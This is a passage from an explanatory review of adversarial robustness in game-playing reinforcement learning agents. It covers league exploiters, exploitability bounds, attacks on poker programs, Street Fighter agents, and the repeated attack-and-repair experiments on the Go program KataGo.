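| Atari Boxing | Faster than with a reward only for the final result, but slower than with a point for each punch landed |
| *For Honor*, a sword-fighting game | 16 successful exploiters in 100 hours, against 13 with the ordinary reward |

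In *For Honor*, an exploiter counted as successful when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. The league took about 6.3 hours per successful exploiter instead of 7.7, a saving of 19%. The percentage saved in training games may be different. The researchers gave every method the same number of hours because the new reward requires an extra neural network calculation.

The main agent from the league with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the main agent from the ordinary league. It won 66% and 70% against main agents from leagues whose exploiters earned points for landing hits or lost points for taking them. But each main agent came from the best of three runs, and nobody trained a new attacker against any of them.

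Having more successful exploiters did not guarantee a better main agent. In 24-hour runs, exploiters penalized for taking hits succeeded more often than ordinary ones, but the main agent trained against them lost 67% of its duels with the ordinary league's main agent. Perhaps the penalty led these exploiters to similar strategies, so the main agent learned less from them.

### One exploiter per generation

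Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, built a league for simulated 11-a-side football. To save computation, they left out league exploiters and used a single exploiter that trained only against the newest main agent. In each generation, this exploiter restarted from one of several policies pretrained in different playing styles. In the later stages, the main agent and the exploiter each took one to two days per generation to reach an 80% win rate.

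The exploiter kept finding ways to beat the newest main agent, which then learned to beat the exploiter. But Song and colleagues did not run the league without the exploiter, so its contribution is unknown.

An earlier failure in the project shows how much the choice of opponents matters. The researchers included the game's built-in team in a PSRO population. That team often ran offside when all its opponents moved upfield, so the learning agents abandoned defence and charged forward. One generation began to defend but lost to the built-in team, and the next gave up defending again. The researchers removed the built-in team from the population. They also found that rewarding passes produced mostly pointless ones, whereas agents with a simple reward for goals learned useful passing by training against a team that pressed hard for the ball.

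### Leagues in 2026

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, ran a controlled test of learned exploiters in a resource-sharing game. At each step, six agents each choose whether to claim the same unit of the resource. A single claimant gets all of it, but several claimants waste part of it and split the rest. The main policy controls agents that try to share fairly, and a selfish agent can exploit them.

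Savcı trained the main policy against either an opponent that always claims or a growing pool of learned exploiters, then froze that policy and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker's score was its share divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means a lone attacker takes everything.

| Part of the resource wasted by a conflict | Fixed opponent in training | Growing pool of exploiters |
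|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 1.36 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 1.20 |

At 90% waste, the pool of exploiters cut a lone attacker's share from 37% to 20%, where a fair share would be 17%. The pool was both learned and more varied than the fixed opponent, so the test does not separate those two effects. The figures also understate the remaining weakness, because when conflicts were very wasteful, a simple program that always claimed took more than the trained attacker did. The game is not zero-sum, so the result may not carry over to zero-sum games like StarCraft.

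Savcı also applied the same league training to three existing fair-sharing methods, but they did not become both efficient and hard to exploit. Exploiters can expose a weakness, but the main agent's objective may keep it from learning a good response.

Other recent leagues use fixed opponents for variety. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing agent that races against its own past versions 75% of the time and against one of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time.

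*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), which tested agents on the card game Exploding Kittens, suggests that training against fixed opponents may not make agents hard for skilled players to beat. Agents that regularly trained against outside opponents did best against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But they placed 17.7th out of 20 on average in a playoff with other trained agents.

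### What makes an exploiter effective

The evidence is clearest for giving exploiters varied goals, because ROA-Star's experiments compared random goals with chosen ones. In a further comparison, explorative exploiters produced a stronger main agent than exploiters with random goals did, and adding exploitative exploiters made it stronger still.

An exploiter that starts as a copy of the main agent is competitive immediately, but it plays the same way, which can limit the weaknesses it finds. An exploiter with a different starting point may find new weaknesses but needs longer to threaten the main agent. None of these experiments changed only the starting point, so the best balance between early strength and new discoveries is unknown.

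Rewards for partial progress let an exploiter learn before its first win, but they also affect which weaknesses it finds. Rewards based on the main agent's value estimates or on summaries of human games could steer an exploiter away from a weakness that those estimates don't reflect and people haven't discovered.

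## Are league-trained agents harder for a new opponent to exploit?

Most published tests of leagues matched the main agent against opponents also trained in a league. A more direct test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new attacker against it, but few researchers have done this with a league-trained agent. In the clearest comparison, from a fighting game, attackers beat the league's agent about as often as they beat agents trained by much simpler methods. In another game, attackers took longer to learn to beat agents that had trained against more opponents. The answer therefore depends partly on whether "harder to exploit" means that attackers win less often or that they need longer to learn to win. It also depends on the attacker's strength, because any agent can look safe against a weak one.

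### What an attack can prove

Computers can calculate exact best responses in limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10^160, and Go has about 10^170, so nobody can search those games completely. An attacker can still use reinforcement learning to look for a best response to the frozen agent, as in a round of PSRO.

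The attacker's score gives only a lower bound on the agent's weakness. If the game is symmetric and a draw counts as half a win, a copy of the agent would score 50% against it. An attacker that scores 90% therefore proves a weakness of at least 40 percentage points, but one that scores 30% proves nothing, since it would have done better by copying the agent.

### Poker programs that did worse than folding

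*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) showed that poker programs can do well in tournaments despite having large weaknesses. The best no-limit programs of the time solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they translated each real situation into the nearest one in the simplified game.

Lisý and Bowling's attacker, called local best response, needs no training, but it must be able to look up how the program would play every possible hand. It works as follows:

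1. It gives each two-card hand that the opponent could hold an equal probability.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies every hand's probability by the chance that the opponent would take that action with that hand. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It estimates the value of each action it could take, assuming that the opponent either folds immediately or that nobody bets again.
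4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value.

For a raise of b chips, the estimate in step 3 is

value = F × pot + (1 − F) × [W × (pot + b) − (1 − W) × (c + b)]

Here F is the chance that the opponent folds, W is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold, and c is the number of chips the attacker must add to match the last bet. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to match, and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning if nobody bets, so checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold half the time, and the attacker would beat the remaining hands 30% of the time, betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5 chips, so the attacker bets even though its hand would probably lose a showdown.

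The table shows its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The last column is for a program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and going all in.

| What the attacker may do | Slumbot | Act1 | Program that distinguishes every hand |
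|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| The four actions above, in the last two betting rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in every round | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

A player who always folds loses 750 units per hand on this scale. Slumbot, Act1 and two older competition programs each lost more than four times that amount to the strongest version of the attacker. In the competition, the margin in every match among the top three programs was under 24 units per hand. Slumbot also beat Act1 in the competition, but it lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

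The estimate for Slumbot varies almost eightfold with the settings of the attacker, local best response, which often did better with fewer options. It is greedy, so when it can bet from the start, it makes large bets before it has learned much about the opponent's hand. Making it wait until the last two rounds to bet largely fixes this. Waiting also helped against a player who always calls. A best response to that player waits for all the cards and then goes all in with the better half of its hands, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it had to wait.

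The last column of the table shows why a failed attack is weak evidence. When the attacker used only the four actions that the program's strategy covered, it lost 536. A full best response limited to the same actions wins 90, so the attacker had missed a small weakness. When it could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403, so the limited attack had also missed a much larger weakness. The program handled the four actions well, but it treated other bets as the nearest ones its strategy covered and responded badly.

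### An attacker that learns and searches

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the rule with a neural network so that the attacker could work in other games. Like local best response, their method, approximate best response, infers what the opponent may be holding from the opponent's known policy. It then samples one of these possibilities and simulates how play might continue. In the simulation, it chooses moves for itself that look promising or that it has seldom tried, and uses the opponent's frozen policy on the opponent's turns. The network estimates the value of each new position the search reaches. After many simulations, the attacker usually plays the move it explored most. The network learns from the results of the games and from the moves the search favored.

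Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker in games where they could calculate exactly how much a best response would win. In seven small games against rough approximations of an equilibrium, the attacker won between 95% and 99.9% of that amount. This shows that it can find weaknesses when they exist, at least in small games.

It does not guarantee success in large ones. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, the learned attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response won less than that from the original Slumbot when it could act freely in every round, but won 4,020 when it had to wait. The learned attacker had the same four actions, so it could have waited too. If the reconstruction was accurate, the learned attacker missed most of a weakness that local best response, a simple rule, could exploit.

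The Go experiments show a similar problem. Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play and search. One version learned to predict the final result of a game, and the other learned to predict its own evaluation 25 steps later. The version trained on final results won only 23% of games against the other, but the attacker beat it in about 20% of games, compared with 40% for the other version. The researchers concluded that the weaker player was less exploitable.

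That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Both attackers won less than half their games, so neither proved that its target had any weakness. The attackers may have been undertrained, and a further experiment supports this. When an attacker trained first against AlphaZero with a single search simulation per move, then with 10, and so on up to the usual 800, its win rate rose to about 90%. Attackers therefore benefit from facing weaker opponents first, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did.

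### Three meanings of "more robust"

Researchers may call an agent more robust for any of three reasons:

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| It loses less to a best response | Measure the winnings of the strongest attacker anyone can build |
| It takes longer to attack | Measure how much training a new attacker needs before it wins |
| It resists known attacks | Play it against attackers that already exist |

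The four-move game shows how these can differ. An agent that throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each has an exploitability of 1/3 because an opponent can throw the well. If the designers made the well's gesture twice as long, a new attacker would need more training to discover it, but the agent's exploitability would still be 1/3. The agent also resists every existing attacker that throws only rock, paper and scissors.

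In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues found that an attacker took longer to learn to exploit one policy than another, although the two had almost identical exploitability. The policy that took longer came from seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm and has an exploitability of 1.01, while the other always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The result can also depend on the attacker. The retrained robot from the 2020 experiment withstood the attacker it had practised against but lost to a new one.

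Which meaning of "harder" matters depends on the attacker. Czempin and Gleave point out that a developer who controls access to an agent can limit how many games an attacker plays against it. In that case, an agent that takes longer to exploit is better defended. The extra time is much less useful against someone who has a copy of the agent and plenty of computing power.

### A league in Street Fighter

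*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared league training with simpler methods by attacking the finished agents. Both players controlled Ryu in *Street Fighter II*. The agents saw the screen image and could perform special moves with a single action.

The simplest method was independent learning, in which two agents train against each other's current versions. Two-timescale learning is the same except that one player learns much more slowly, which guarantees convergence under certain theoretical conditions. The other methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and a small version of AlphaStar's league. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. All five methods started from a policy that had trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

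Li and colleagues froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an attacker with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, until it stopped improving. They repeated this for three random seeds. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the agent on the left of the screen, and the second is for the agent on the right.

| Method | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | Attacker's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
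|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player training only | – | – | 99% / 99% | 0.98 |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% | 0.87 |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% | 0.86 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% | 0.95 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% | 0.85 |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% | 0.88 |

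The last column converts the win rates to the usual scale, where a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Li and colleagues measure exploitability by the win rate itself, but even a perfect agent would then score 50%, because the best response to it would still win half the games.

League training produced the highest-rated agent on the left and came within 14 points of PSRO on the right. Its left-hand agent was rated 600 points above the one from independent learning, a gap at which the stronger of two opponents would win about 97% of games. Yet the attackers did almost equally well against both methods. They won slightly less often against the league's agent on the left and slightly more often on the right, but these differences mean little because the reported uncertainties are as large as 5 percentage points.

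Li and colleagues conclude that two-player methods "such as League and PSRO can help to improve the robustness of learned policies". Their comparison supports this only relative to the single-player policy, which lost 99% of its games to the attacker. Independent learning improved on that policy by about as much as the league did, with about one fourteenth of the training steps. The results therefore suggest a small benefit from training against a learning opponent, but no additional benefit from exploiters or a population. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 thesis by one of the FightLadder researchers, repeats Li and colleagues' conclusion.

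Lower bounds on exploitability normally cannot rank agents, because a better attacker might change the order, but these bounds are so close to the maximum that they leave little room for a hidden advantage. Exploitability cannot exceed 1, and the league's is at least 0.88, so the league can be at most about 0.12 less exploitable than independent learning, apart from sampling error.

The test is less fair to PSRO and fictitious self-play than to the league, because their theory concerns a mixture of policies and Li and colleagues attacked single ones. The same objection does not apply to the league, which is supposed to produce one main agent that is strong on its own. But the league that Li and colleagues tested was much smaller than AlphaStar's and had no human games to start from, so a larger one might do better.

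The win rates also do not measure how long each attacker took to succeed, so the league's agents could still have taken longer to exploit. Even if they did, human testers found weaknesses and beat the trained agents fairly consistently with a simple plan of defending and using low kicks at the right moment.

### More opponents in Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave measured how long an attack takes. They trained a main agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points. Training alternated between improving the opponents against the main agent and improving the main agent against all of them. Each opponent was therefore a kind of main exploiter, but the method did not use AlphaStar's restarts, saved versions or special matchmaking.

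For each population size, the researchers trained five main agents, called victims, for 25 million steps each. Every opponent in a victim's population trained for the same number of steps. The researchers then attacked each victim with three new agents, for a total of 15 attacks per population size. The attackers trained for up to 50 million steps.

One of the two games was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which a player who is hit loses a point. Against victims trained by self-play, attackers were winning on average after fewer than 15 million steps, or less than 60% of the victim's own training. Czempin and Gleave then tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Attacks generally took longer as the population grew, although the results were noisy and the improvement became smaller at the larger sizes. With 80 opponents, an attacker needed almost twice as many steps as against a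 self-play victim, but this defence required 81 times as much training in total.

The larger population only delayed attackers, and those that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the attackers' average score began to fall after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end of the experiment.

That reversal is better evidence about the attackers than about the victims. An attacker that was winning after 15 million steps had already exposed a weakness in its victim, and someone who wanted to exploit that victim could keep that version of the attacker, so exploitability should be judged by the best version of each attacker rather than the last. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play victims was less stable. These victims also varied widely, and some were hard to attack at all,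 whereas results against population-trained victims were more consistent. Population training may therefore help partly by making an unusually fragile agent less likely.

The second game, Simple Push, puts two players on an open surface with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target and tries to be near it. The aggressor has to work out the target from the defender's movements, get close to it and keep the defender away.

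In the ordinary version of the game, attackers found no way to exploit self-play agents. The researchers then let each player send the other one of 50 symbols at every step. The symbols have no effect on the rules or the score, so a perfect player would ignore them. With the symbols added, an attacker in the defender's role scored almost twice as much as the ordinary self-play defender had. In smaller trials, attacks also worked with 100 symbols but failed with the smallest number tested. The symbols gave attackers more ways to put the victim in a situation that training had not prepared it for.

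Attackers gained much less when they played the aggressor, so the researchers concentrated on protecting victims in that role. They trained the aggressor against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents. After 25 million steps, new attackers scored only about as well against these victims as ordinary opponents did. After 50 million steps, they scored slightly better than ordinary opponents. Training against two opponents protected the aggressor as well as training against sixteen.

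Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, so a few opponents can cover them, while Laser Tag allows more variation. They also raise the possibility that the added channel created a superficial weakness, which even a little variety in training would remove. If the number of broad strategies determines how many opponents are needed, a complicated game might still need only a moderate population. If the weakness was superficial, the Simple Push result is weak evidence about other games.

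In both games, the attackers used the same learning algorithm as the training opponents. Czempin and Gleave expected this to help the defence, because a new attacker would probably resemble an opponent the victim had already met. They acknowledge that a different kind of attack might still succeed. Their results therefore show that the victims take longer to attack with this method, but not how much a best response would win.

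### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for two-on-two Pokémon battles, in which both players choose their moves at the same time, and then attacked them. They used self-play, fictitious play and double oracle, starting either from scratch or from a policy that imitated human games. They varied the number of teams an agent had to learn, from 1 to 30.

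For each number of teams, they froze the agent with the highest rating and trained an attacker that started from the imitation policy. Different methods had produced the best agents:

| Number of teams | Method of the top-rated agent | Attacker's win rate after 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation, then fictitious play | About 100% |
| 3 | Imitation, then self-play | About 100% |
| 10 | Imitation, then double oracle | About 100% |
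| 30 | Imitation, then fictitious play | About 100% |

Neither fictitious play nor double oracle prevented a complete defeat. When an agent plays several teams, the exploitability score uses the attacker's best result, so an uneven matchup between two teams may have contributed. An uneven matchup cannot explain the defeat of the agent that knew only one team, because both players used that team. For fictitious play, Angliss and colleagues kept only the newest policy, not the average that the theory recommends. As in Street Fighter, the test therefore shows that the individual policies were exploitable but does not show how a mixture would have done.

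The one-team agent was good by ordinary standards. It won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. It also had a weakness against another agent in the experiment, which was trained by fictitious play without imitation and beat it in 83 of 100 games despite a lower rating.

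In Ananda Kumar's experiments with Exploding Kittens, the agents' ranking depended heavily on their opponents. The agents that did best against outside opponents did poorly in the playoff. Late in training, they had played nearly 60% of their games against fixed opponents, about twice the share under another training recipe. An otherwise identical version without this setting did worse against all four outside opponents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent trained mostly against its own past versions learns to beat strong players that play the way it does, which are the players it meets in the playoff. Both rankings measure resistance to existing opponents, so neither shows which agent would hold up better against a new attacker.

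The strongest recent evidence for training against a population comes from Savcı's resource-sharing game. New attackers gained much less from agents trained against a growing pool of exploiters than from agents trained against one fixed opponent, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of training did not overlap at any of the four levels of waste. This result is easier to achieve in the resource-sharing game than in a fighting game because each player has only two choices at every step, so a few exploiters can cover much of what an attacker might try.

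At two of the waste levels, Savcı recorded when the trained attacker claimed the resource. It claimed almost nothing during the first three quarters of the game, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the other agents had little time to respond. This helps explain why the program that always claimed could outdo it. The other agents discouraged the trained attacker by contesting its claims, but the program kept claiming regardless. Savcı therefore tests each agent against both opponents and reports the worse result.

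## Can repeated attack and repair make a Go program robust?

Developers can use an attacker to repair an agent as well as to measure its robustness. They train the agent against the attacker that beat it, freeze the agent again, and train a new attacker against it. They repeat this until new attackers stop finding weaknesses, which may never happen.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tried one round of attack and repair in the robot experiment. Retraining the victim cut the original attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A robot that practised only against the attacker forgot how to play a normal opponent. One that practised against both did better, but the normal opponent still won 57% of their games, up from 48% before the retraining.

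The new attackers that beat the retrained robots won at least as often as the original attacker had. They lay on the ground and tripped the victim, whereas the original had made it fall over without touching it. The new attackers also beat the robot that had not been retrained, so it had both weaknesses from the start, and retraining had fixed only one.

It takes more than one round of attack and repair to learn whether a program's weaknesses eventually run out. The most thorough test was in Go, where researchers ran nine rounds on a program far stronger than any amateur.

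### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the attacks began, learned mainly by self-play. In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but, according to the researchers' website *Adversarial policies in Go*, still predicts with high confidence that it will win many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

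The attacker is otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move. This is measured in visits, the number of times the search extends or revisits a line of play. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits. The original attacker won 97% of games against the June 2022 version at 4,096 visits, and 72% even at ten million. One of the researchers behind *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs with it, without help from a computer.

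### Practising on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began a simple repair by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attacker's games. Online players then found other rings that fooled KataGo, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent as the collection of positions grew. The repaired program stopped losing to the original attacker.

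Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report the results of training new attackers against the repaired versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table gives each attacker's training as a share of KataGo's, with both measured in days of work for one V100 graphics processor (GPU-days). An attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo version | Attack | Attacker's share of computing | Attacker's win rate |
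|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

For comparison, a copy of KataGo would win half its games and would cost 100%.

In the gift attack, which was new and involved no ring, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

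In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for 293 more GPU-days, after which it beat the May 2024 version of KataGo with a larger, oblong ring. The extra training used less than 1% as much compute as KataGo's training.

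The attackers also differed, so the higher win rates against later versions don't show that KataGo was getting worse. The newest attacker won 35% of its games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, compared with 56% against the version it had trained on.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repair depended on people to collect the positions, and most of KataGo's training remained ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and gave the attacker a much larger share of the games. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo as the defender and the original cyclic attacker. Each round had two stages:

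1. Repair. The defender continued training, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% in self-play. The researchers stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
2. Attack. They froze the defender, and the attacker continued training against it. The defender began with very little search, and the researchers usually doubled its visits whenever the attacker won about 75% of games. They stopped when the attacker won most games at a chosen level of search or when it had used up its computing budget.

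The 18% was a compromise, because in trials a share of 20% or more often weakened the defender's ordinary play, while 5% or less slowed the repair. The defender learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker, so games against the attacker supplied about 10% of the training data.

Each attacker except the ninth was in effect an exploiter, because the defender then trained against it. At 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against, though it rarely reached 100%. The final defender also beat all eight earlier attackers from the loop, probably because games from every earlier round stayed in its training data.

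The researchers trained the ninth attacker for longer than most of the others and did not repair the defender afterwards. This attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a defender using more than 512 visits.

The ninth attacker's 42% win rate shows a blind spot in the defender, because the attacker has a much smaller network, uses only 600 visits per move, and wins by capturing a ring that an amateur could have defended. That win rate doesn't prove that the defender is exploitable in the strict sense, because a copy of the defender would win 50% of its games. The 59% win rate at 4,096 visits proves a weakness of at least 9 percentage points.

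The repairs also seem to have made the defender worse at ordinary Go. The unrepaired June 2022 version won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. That was a higher win rate than the ninth attacker's, so the most successful known opponent at this level of search was now a better Go player, not an attacker. The loop therefore lowered the highest known win rate against the defender at 4,096 visits from the cyclic attacker's 97% to 66%, though a better attacker could raise it again.

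### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues put the ninth attacker's computing at 26% of the defender's, counting the earlier training behind each. The defender's 28,296 GPU-days include 21,681 for KataGo's original training, 282 for the nine repairs, and about 6,300 for the attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker's 7,337 include the original attacker and all nine rounds of attack. Someone who already had the eighth attacker would have needed only the last 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the defender's total.

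A fairer test of the finished defender is an attacker from outside the loop, because the ninth had learned from a series of intermediate defenders that an outsider would not have. The researchers trained two:

| Attacker | Starting point | Share of defender's computing | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | An early version of the original attacker, before it learned to make rings | 5% | 81% | 4% |
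| "Stalling" | The original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Ninth | The eighth attacker | 26% | – | 59% |

The atari attacker is named after a Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move. It leaves many such stones on the board while it builds its ring, and at the critical moment the defender connects two of its own groups instead of capturing one of these stones. After 500 GPU-days of training, the attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker took longer to learn to beat the unrepaired KataGo, so the repairs did not delay a new attack at this level of search.

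The stalling attacker passes on its first few turns. The researchers' page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that changing one KataGo setting, so that the program does not pass in reply, defeats this attacker. The researchers expect that they would have found a different attack if they had trained with the changed setting.

### How much search protects

At 4,096 visits, the defender beat the atari and stalling attackers almost every time. This is useful protection for anyone who has the computing power to search that much on every move. At 512 visits, an eighth as much search, the atari attacker still won 81% of games. Since 512 visits is well above the threshold for superhuman play, superhuman strength alone does not protect against this attacker.

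More search helped much less against the ninth attacker. Raising the defender's visits from 4,096 to 65,536 lowered that attacker's win rate only from 59% to 42%. Tseng and colleagues also found that the defender had to increase its search more to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed.

Part of the reason may be how long the mistake takes to show. The gift attack depends on an exchange of a few moves, which a modest search can play out. By contrast, in one game the ninth attacker finished surrounding the ring on move 193 but didn't capture it until move 231. A search that stops before the capture has to rely on the network's evaluation, which rates the ring as safe.

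The low win rates at 4,096 visits may also be partly due to ending training too early. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari attacker had stopped improving by the time the researchers ended its training, and they couldn't tell whether more training would have produced a similar jump. The ninth attacker's success shows that there were strategies that worked against deep search.

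Failed attacks also made some defenders within the loop look more robust than they were. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against defenders that used 16 or more visits, but the ninth attacker later beat all three defenders at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably become stuck on a strategy that only partly worked, and it is unclear how much the defender gained from practising against them.

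### Why the repairs did not carry over

One possible explanation is that the defender faced too few distinct attacks. All of its training attackers used rings, and each tended to use only one or two kinds. The second attacker, for example, made a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth made a small diamond. Repairing a fixed attack took little computing, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. Their own collection stayed small because the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the repairs.

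How large a collection would have to be depends on how many kinds of ring there are. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists some of the ways that fights between surrounded groups can differ: how many empty points are next to each group, whether the groups share those points, how large their enclosed spaces are, and whether the fight involves two, three or four groups. If rings differed in just ten such ways, each with two possibilities, there would be 1,024 kinds. Nine attackers could not cover many of them unless the defender learned something that applied to the rest.

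The attackers' common origin may also have limited the range of attacks the defender faced. Each attacker in the loop was trained from the previous one, and all of them descended from the original cyclic attacker, so they could have kept making rings because they inherited the strategy. The atari attacker partly tests this. It started from a version that did not yet make rings and learned to make them anyway. But that version came from the same training run as the original attacker, and the two play similarly in some ways.

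Other runs confirm that the starting point matters. An attacker that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps. The gift attacker started from the same early version as the atari attacker but faced a different defender, and it found a weakness unrelated to rings. Nobody has run the loop with several attackers from unrelated starting points, so it is unknown how much variety that would add.

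A third explanation is that the network learns to handle each variant without learning the general idea. The attacks look much the same to a person, and the defence against each is to capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring. Someone who has learned to stop one attack can almost certainly stop the others. The defender beat eight attackers of this kind but still lost most of its games to the ninth at 4,096 visits.

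Wu suggested a mechanism in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. A group of stones is safer when it has more empty points next to it, called liberties. The network may in effect count these by moving along the group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network would keep going around, counting the same liberties several times. Wu calls this an oversimplification, but he estimates that such a method works on more than 99.9% of positions from natural games, which would explain why self-play never corrected the fault.

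The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. A few attackers would be enough if the network generalized well, but even a varied collection will leave gaps if it generalizes poorly.

### Changing the network

If poor generalization is the problem, a different kind of network might help. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points and so may struggle with a ring of stones that spans the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

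The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This extra training took a lot of compute, about 400 GPU-days compared with 563 for the transformer itself. But the attacker's success shows that convolution alone does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause, because playing a single opponent that chooses moves in the same way may discourage exploration.

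A 2025 experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates that suggestion. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One network was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Each network then played the original cyclic attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

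Since the convolutional network had learned only from human games, self-play can't be the only cause. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the more general problem may be that neither human games nor self-play contains enough of them. The mixed network's better result is encouraging, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and the pure transformer had also looked safe against the old attacker.

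### Methods that nobody has tried on KataGo

The nine-round loop trained one defender and one attacker, each against the other's latest version. It did not use several exploiters, as a league does, or populations, as PSRO does, so its failure does not directly test either method.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover cyclic attacks and remove them through training. They also mention DeepNash, a Stratego program that approximates a Nash equilibrium, and defences that keep learning while under attack. A population would address the lack of variety, but it might not make the network generalize. In Laser Tag, Czempin and Gleave's populations only delayed new attackers.

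KataGo's developers have continued to train it on hand-made positions. In the undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", because a position can always turn up with a combination of features that the training examples did not cover.

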